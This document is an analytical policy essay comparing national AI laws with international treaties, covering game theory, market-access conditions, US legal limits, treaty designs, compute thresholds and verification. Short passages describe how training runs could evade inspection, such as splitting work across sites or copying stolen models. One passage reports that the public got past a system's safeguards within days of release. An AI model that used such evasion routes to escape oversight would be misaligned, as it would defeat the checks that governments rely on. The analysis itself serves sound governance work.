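This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from regulating together, but each would gain $3 billion more by cheating while the other complies. An agreement will hold only if cheating costs more than that.

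With these figures, a country benefits from regulating alone when more than 70 per cent of the harm falls at home. When the share is between 50 and 70 per cent, it benefits from regulating only if the other country does too.

But the amount of harm at home matters more than its percentage of the global total. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If its developers caused expected harm of $1 trillion a year, spread evenly over the world's population, the American share would be $40 billion. That far exceeds the $7 billion that regulating alone costs in the example, so the United States should regulate whether or not China does. Self-interest is therefore a stronger reason for national law when the possible harm is catastrophic than when it is modest.

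But a country's law helps less if foreign developers would cause the same disaster anyway. Suppose the laboratories in each of two countries independently have a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The combined chance is 19 per cent, and a law that eliminated the risk in one country would cut it to 10 per cent. If the chance in each country is 90 per cent, the same law would cut the combined chance only from 99 to 90 per cent. A second law, in the other country, would remove the remaining 90 percentage points. People who think disaster is unlikely but serious can therefore expect national law to achieve a good deal, while those who think it nearly certain have the strongest reason to insist on international agreement.

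### Which table fits AI

Scholars disagree about how game theory applies to states' choices. Druzin and colleagues describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of a race to build superintelligence make it a trust dilemma, in which restraint is a sound strategy if the other side shows it too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by assigning a value to each outcome. It first values mutual restraint at 3, the same as racing alone, then raises it to 5 for each side on the judgement that cooperation would reduce the risks. The conclusion depends on that judgement, because restraint has no advantage over racing alone without it.

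*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-player game in which unsafe development pays more in every round. If players bear no risk from their own unsafe development, both do best when both develop unsafely, so neither would want a safety agreement. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, they would do better overall if both developed safely, although unsafe development still pays more in each round.

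Existing laws suggest that the answer depends on how much a rule would hold back a country's own developers. The EU, California, New York and Illinois required testing or disclosure without waiting for China, so they evidently thought such rules worth having even if China had none. No government has ordered all its laboratories to slow down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes this to the belief that AI is an arms race, and argues that the G7 kept its risk reports voluntary so that no member would hold back its own industry. Rules on testing, security and incident reporting probably belong in the first table, while a long pause probably belongs in the second or third.

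### Conditions for entering a large market

National law could close most of the gaps because so few countries host frontier developers. According to ECFR's *Capability club*, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from everywhere else.

If the United States and China do not legislate, other countries can still regulate frontier developers through access to their markets. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members require testing before release and independent audits as a condition of access to their combined markets. Suppose meeting these requirements would cost a developer $3 billion a year, however many countries impose them, and the developer makes $1 billion a year in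 profit in each country. It would leave if only one country imposed them, but if four did, leaving would lose it $4 billion a year, so it would do better to comply. The countries could do this without a treaty by passing matching statutes and recognising each other's audits.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can choose to sell only its older models in the EU. Governments could prevent this by barring a developer from selling anything in their markets unless all its laboratories followed the rules. This would also make relocation less attractive, because moving a laboratory to a country with weak laws would not restore access to the market.

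However, these countries depend on American models. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, observes that the June order against Anthropic cut off America's allies as a side effect of a domestic decision. A hospital may suffer more from losing a model than the developer does from losing the hospital as a customer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve some choice. Their threat is most credible when at least one good developer complies, because customers can then switch to it.

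Conditions on market access have little effect on developers that do not need the market. A rival state's military laboratory may have no foreign customers, and a group that gives away its model weights has no sales to lose. National law therefore works well for commercial developers but poorly for rival states and groups that release open weights.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

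An American safety statute would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish his encryption program. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the program's source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the opinion and the case ended without a binding ruling. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI algorithms but not model weights. That distinction is sensible because researchers read algorithms to learn ideas, while weights are mainly useful for running a model.

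Congress could therefore probably require a licence to release a model, especially if officials had to apply clear criteria and decide quickly, and the developer could challenge their decision in court. It would find it harder to make AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for some nuclear research. Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be hard to prove because experts disagree about AI.

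Administrative law is a bigger obstacle to licensing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A president therefore cannot safely build a licensing system on an old, vaguely worded statute.

Even after Congress passes a statute, an agency may take years to write the rules. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If that pace continued, the length would double six times during a two-year rulemaking, and models could complete tasks about 64 times as long by the end as at the start. Congress could shorten the delay by putting the first thresholds in the statute and letting the agency issue interim rules.

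The Constitution also entitles a company to fair procedures before the government takes away a legal right. Mark and Scher think this requirement poses little risk if the statute makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

States have some room to act if Congress does not. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's welfare standards for pork sold there, although most of the farms were in other states. California could use this precedent to defend safety conditions on AI models sold in the state, unless Congress overrode them.

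A treaty would not remove the free-speech problem, because the Supreme Court said in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

### Competition law when companies slow down together

Companies could slow down without a statute, but agreeing with each other to do so may be illegal. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises his three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and then global coordination. A company can admit evaluators on its own, as Anthropic promised to do, but common limits would require competitors to coordinate.

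American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall into this category.

Safety may not be a defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust statute.

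The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and others pause similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies is much riskier, while separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend. But the notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause reliable also help to prove an illegal agreement.

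Some lawyers are more optimistic that competition law would let AI companies cooperate on safety. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. The article also cites the European Commission's fine of about $1 billion on carmakers that agreed not to reduce emissions further than the law required. That agreement capped quality, whereas AI companies could agree on a minimum level of safety. Huijts thinks that EU law may allow carefully structured talks on common standards if they do not keep new competitors out.

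The discussion has already led four subscribers to file a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case relies on public statements by the other companies' leaders supporting Amodei's essay. This looks weak, because claimants must show an agreement, not just similar opinions. But lawyers are cautious because a company that loses an antitrust case can have to pay three times the damages. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security.

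Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the industry's request as a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He is concerned that the largest companies would use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals.

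Official guidance would be a more modest remedy than an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan by issuing a business review letter. Such a letter would help companies share test methods or warnings about attacks, but it does not stop private claimants or state attorneys general from suing.

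A statute is a safer way to bring about a real pause because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal duty to stop at a specified danger threshold are not conspiring with each other. National law can solve the antitrust problem, but an American statute would still not slow Chinese developers. The state newspaper China Daily similarly objected to Amodei's plan, saying that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" (reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

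### Trade measures instead of a treaty

A country can use trade to make a rival regulate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B gains $9 billion if it leaves regulation to A, and $6 billion if it regulates too. If A regulates and threatens trade restrictions that would cost B more than $3 billion a year, B does better to regulate. Both countries then gain $6 billion without a treaty, provided B believes the threat.

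Trade law leaves some room for this. The United States once banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, but in 2001 it accepted a revised version that let exporting countries protect turtles with other methods that worked about as well. A government could similarly refuse AI services from countries without comparable safety laws, although different trade rules cover services. But a large country might retaliate, and a trade war could harm A more than B's safety law helped it.

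The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the United States give China equal access to advanced chips if China limits the use of AI to improve AI. China has little reason to adopt such limits if it expects the American chip restrictions to last, because better algorithms are its best hope of catching up with fewer chips. The two governments could carry out the exchange through their own regulations. The current restrictions, including the November chip rule, give Washington something to offer.

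The drawback would be serious, since the Institute admits that Chinese developers could quickly catch up and might take the lead. China could also break its promise later and keep the chips it had already received. The United States could reduce that risk by supplying chips in stages, each only after proof that China was observing the limits. China would want similar proof about American laboratories, but export rules don't let either government inspect the other's laboratories.

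## Judging the proposed treaties

A treaty could let governments inspect each other's laboratories, which their own laws cannot do. Researchers and campaigners have published several designs, but governments are not yet negotiating any. The designs differ mainly in how far they limit AI development, how inspectors would check compliance, and what happens when a state cheats or leaves.

### Four designs

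A framework convention sets broad duties first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas recommend one for AI because countries that disagree about specific rules could still join the same system. Without one, they think, the United States and its allies might write a treaty that protects their lead in AI, and China might lead a rival treaty that stresses sharing AI's benefits.

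Villalobos and Maas accept that vague duties could come too late, so they want a hybrid that also sets detailed rules from the start wherever states already agree. Their examples include a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, may pursue the wrong aims, or are very easy to misuse. But states may agree on less than these examples suggest, because a ban on long-range planning could cover the agents that leading companies already sell. Governments would probably sign the vague duties and postpone the ban.

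*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would set a computing threshold and examine models above it at intervals during training. A developer could continue only while the institutes were satisfied that its model posed no unacceptable risk. If they found such a risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

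This design is the closest to a licence, but it depends heavily on who judges the risk. A national institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so an American institute would decide whether an American company must stop, and China would have to trust it. The proposal also gives no figure for unacceptable risk. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. AI testers cannot yet measure risk that well, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

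A third group of proposals would limit development whether or not anyone had shown a particular model to be dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train any model for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. Some drafts are stricter. Tolga Bilge's would let only a joint international laboratory train models above one threshold, and would ban all training above a higher one.

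Finally, Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international agency that certifies countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its rules met international standards and it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified countries. National regulators would still license the developers. The agency would have much less power than a joint laboratory, but the trade restrictions would be a real penalty for countries that failed to qualify.

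| Design | Trigger | Verification | Sanctions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Broad duties on joining; detailed rules where states agree | An institution from the start, or a basic system to develop later | Loss of market access or shared benefits | Not specified |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | A computing threshold that safety institutes set | Audits, chip tracking, remote monitoring, inspections | Members must pause dangerous projects; no set penalty for a member that refuses | Not specified |
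| Temporary cap (Finke) | A fixed limit on training computation | Assumed, not designed | Mainly damage to reputation | Ends after five years unless extended; earlier withdrawal on four months' notice |
| Certification agency (Trager and colleagues) | A computing threshold for national licences | The agency checks each country's regulation | Trade restrictions | Not specified |

### Choosing the threshold

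Most proposals base their thresholds on computing power because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 operations, which is 100,000 times lower than California's threshold in SB 53. PauseAI, a campaign group, suggests 10^25.

A rough calculation shows what each threshold would mean for inspectors. Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40 per cent of peak speed.

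| Threshold | Who uses it | What a developer needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 1 chip for 29 days |
| 10^23 | Bilge, for the joint laboratory | 29 chips for 100 days |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | 290 chips for 100 days |
| 10^25 | PauseAI; the EU AI Act | 2,900 chips for 100 days |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 29,000 chips for 100 days |

A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models but is much harder to enforce. Inspectors could plausibly find 29,000 chips, which draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes, but they could not find every chip in a university basement. A treaty with the lowest threshold would therefore need close surveillance of ordinary computing.

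### How inspectors could check

If members agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without approval, inspectors would start by tracking AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, so a few firms could report most new production. Each chip could carry a physical identifier, and sellers would report every transfer to an international registry. Customs and financial records would help expose unreported sales.

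The inspectors would then look for the data centres. Satellites can spot large ones, infrared cameras can detect their heat, and electricity records show how much power they use. Inspectors would have reason to visit a site that draws 40 megawatts but has no chips in the registry.

Finding a data centre does not show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. Cloud companies could identify their customers, report how much computing each one uses, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Chips could also carry software that detects when someone has linked too many of them together. Scholefield and colleagues consider such hardware controls the least feasible form of verification, because they need more research and might require owners to modify or replace existing chips.

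Inspectors on site could compare the operator's records with the number of chips and the electricity bill. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine. Members could also demand a challenge inspection, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international team that reports only whether the site complied would protect companies' secrets better than inspectors from a rival country.

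### What could escape notice

The records would have to be very accurate. If a data centre with 100,000 chips could not account for 5 per cent of its work over a year, the missing computation would be about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is below a limit of 10^26 but about six times a limit of 10^25. A developer could also split a training run among several sites so that each looked harmless.

Chip tracking will cover a smaller share of chips as China makes more of its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build a domestic supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The registry would therefore need Chinese factories to report too. It would also miss chips sold before it opened, unless members declared their existing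 stocks.

Some dangers need little new computation. A thief can copy an existing model, and a developer can make a model more capable after its main training run or give it more computing power when it answers. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap on computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, after five years a developer could do the equivalent of 243 times as much computation within the same limit. Finke accepts that a cap would slow progress but not stop it.

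Verification can still support a narrower treaty. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not agree on the inspections that an underground ban would need. A first AI treaty could likewise cover only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect, and leave smaller dangerous models to national law.

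### How large the penalty must be

Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and inspectors visit a random 10 of them each year. If every visit exposes any forbidden training from that year, a country that cheats has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cheating gained a country an extra $3 billion a year, so the penalty would have to exceed $15 billion to outweigh that gain. If satellites and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 60 per cent, a penalty of just over $5 billion would be enough.

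Trade restrictions could reach that size, but damage to a country's reputation might not. Finke relies on reputational damage mainly because the paper deliberately assumes that members cannot stop each other. Another idea is for members to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt training by withholding its key. That would be a much stronger sanction, but nobody has yet built such a system, and a government might fear that a rival would use it during a war.

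A financial penalty would not deter a government that expected secret AI development to give it lasting military superiority. Against such a government, a treaty would serve mainly to warn other countries, so its usefulness would depend on whether inspectors discovered the project early enough for those countries to respond.

### Leaving a treaty

Governments usually want the option to withdraw from a treaty. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows it only if the members intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice. Many arms treaties include a clause that lets a member leave early if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

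These clauses have a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, on six months' notice, to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it revived that notice and claimed to be free of the treaty the next day, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

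Finke recommends that a treaty capping AI let members withdraw with four months' notice. Finke reasons that a country outside the treaty might buy enough chips to catch up, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With that notice period, members would have time to build their own and stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

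Four months' notice gives less protection against a member that leaves for its own advantage. If it already had large data centres for permitted uses, it would not need to build anything. With 100,000 chips it could reach 10^26 operations 29 days after its notice expired, so the other members would have about five months from the first warning. A longer notice period would help them, but it would also tempt a country that felt threatened to cheat instead of waiting.

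Ending a cap because AI has become safer is harder still. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified how members would know its purpose had been achieved. A treaty could require a model that resists attack by skilled testers, but relying on such a test could end the cap too early. In one test Finke describes, hired testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and no single tester got past its safeguards in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days.

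Finke's plan would also give an impatient member considerable power. After five years, the agreement ends unless the members agree on conditions for raising the cap or on a two-year extension. If unanimity is required, one country could end the cap by refusing both. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but the United States and China would both insist on belonging to it.

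### Whether treaties change what states do

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies that had measured the effects of particular treaties, then statistically combined the results of the 82 more rigorous ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not.

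Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results in those other fields. Complaint procedures and reporting duties are common in treaties, but the study found no comparable evidence for either. The treaties that worked appeared to do so by changing what governments considered normal, rather than through long legal processes.

The study gives good reason to doubt a framework convention that has neither enforcement nor trade measures. It is less informative about an arms-control agreement between two powers. States choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to estimate what they would have done otherwise, and an average effect can hide a few great successes. Trade treaties may also work because each member profits by complying, and adding a trade clause to an AI treaty would only partly reproduce that advantage. Still, the finding favours Trager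 and colleagues' certification scheme, which makes access to trade depend on regulation.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. A few companies made most of the chemicals, as a few companies now make frontier AI. But manufacturers could develop substitutes and keep selling refrigerators, while a company that stops training a more powerful model has no obvious substitute to sell.

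### How long treaties take

| Agreement | First negotiating session | Adopted | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Kyoto Protocol | August 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 6 months |
| Paris Agreement | May 2012 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4 years 6 months |

All three agreements built on an earlier framework convention, so the table understates how long the full process took. Talks on the ozone convention began in 1982, seven years before the Montreal Protocol took effect. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. They propose shortening the wait for AI protocols by listing the protocols' subjects in the convention and setting deadlines for negotiating them, although governments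 may still fail to agree.

A treaty can be as quick as national law. The Montreal Protocol took about as long as the two-year American rulemaking discussed earlier. Negotiators finished the 1963 nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks on a wider ban, and it took effect that October. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. They applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way for almost half a century.

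The Kyoto Protocol was slow to take effect partly because countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions had to join first. The United States refused, so the others had to wait for Russia. An AI treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, but if it could not take effect until both had joined, either could delay it indefinitely.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

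Governments were far apart on how to govern AI during the UN General Assembly's opening week in September. On 21 September, the day of the 22-country call for a possible new institution, the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The next day António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international co-operation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, but a briefing cannot make any of these mandatory.

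Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, responded by urging every country to introduce licensing, liability and conditions on market access immediately. He also wanted a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. Most of these measures would be national laws, which suggests that even strong supporters of international action do not want governments to wait for a treaty.

Meanwhile, US and Chinese officials discussed AI directly during trade consultations, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. Later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"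 would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share good practice in testing models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content or timing. China's official account was also general. Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

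Bessent described one specific agreement, on military AI, in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the first rule but not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, so there is no way to tell which rule the leaders meant.

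Talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a 128-member convention that works by consensus, as do the review conferences on biological weapons, so a single country can block a decision. Negotiators on frontier AI could avoid this by choosing a forum that votes, but outvoted countries could still refuse to join the treaty.

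### Bad rules and concentrated power

A treaty could also lock in the wrong rule, because treaties are hard to amend. A computing threshold that looks sensible in 2027 could be useless by 2030. Drafters can reduce this risk by putting the duty in the treaty's main text and the threshold in an annex that is easier to amend. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, members would review the computing threshold at least once a year.

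If computing power stops being a good guide to danger, however, frequent revision will not be enough, and members would need to agree on a different measure. Finke discusses restricting particular abilities instead, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure them reliably. Because members may need to replace the measure, a short first agreement seems better than a permanent one, even though developers could spend its last months preparing to race when it ends.

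The objection about power applies most strongly to a joint international laboratory. If it alone could build the most advanced AI, whoever controlled the laboratory might become more powerful than any member state. Supporters reply that a few companies already hold much of this power, and that governments could supervise one shared project more easily. Supervision would be easier only if the governments could agree on who runs the project. Scholefield and colleagues would avoid the problem by not exempting an international laboratory from their treaty.

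Even a simple cap would affect countries unequally. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If both countries stopped at the same limit, Chinese developers could reach it while American ones waited, so the United States would give up its lead but gain protection against being overtaken. Countries without frontier developers might object that the leaders had kept the most powerful existing models for themselves, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Sharing access to those models and their benefits could persuade some of the objecting countries to join.

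### A bilateral deal or soft law instead

A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing power and need only two parties to agree. It could still be a binding treaty, like New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Talks on New START began in 2009, and it took effect in February 2011. But a two-party treaty is fragile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a successor.

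Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, as Barack Obama did when he joined the Paris Agreement, but a successor can abandon them just as easily. Such an agreement could commit the United States to report incidents and exchange test results, but it could not by itself give the government new powers over American companies.

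Trump's position leaves more room for a bilateral deal than for a global agency. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", yet he has promised guardrails with Xi. The two governments could carry out a limited agreement through their own officials and avoid the dispute over an international body. If they promised to limit AI training, they would still need a way to check each other's laboratories.

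Soft law is quicker and suits subjects on which countries have little reason to cheat. A non-binding channel for reporting incidents could work, because both the United States and China would benefit from knowing that an escaped AI agent was heading for their hospitals. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in a short memorandum in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Common methods for testing models could also spread through soft law. It is less suited to a promise to stop a profitable training run, because each country has a reason to break that promise when the other cannot detect it.

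A bilateral deal also would not bind other countries. If a developer in a third country approached the same limit, the United States and China could refuse to sell it chips or threaten its access to their markets. But that country's government would be more likely to accept the limit if it had helped to write it, so the two powers might start with their own agreement and open it to others before a third country catches up.
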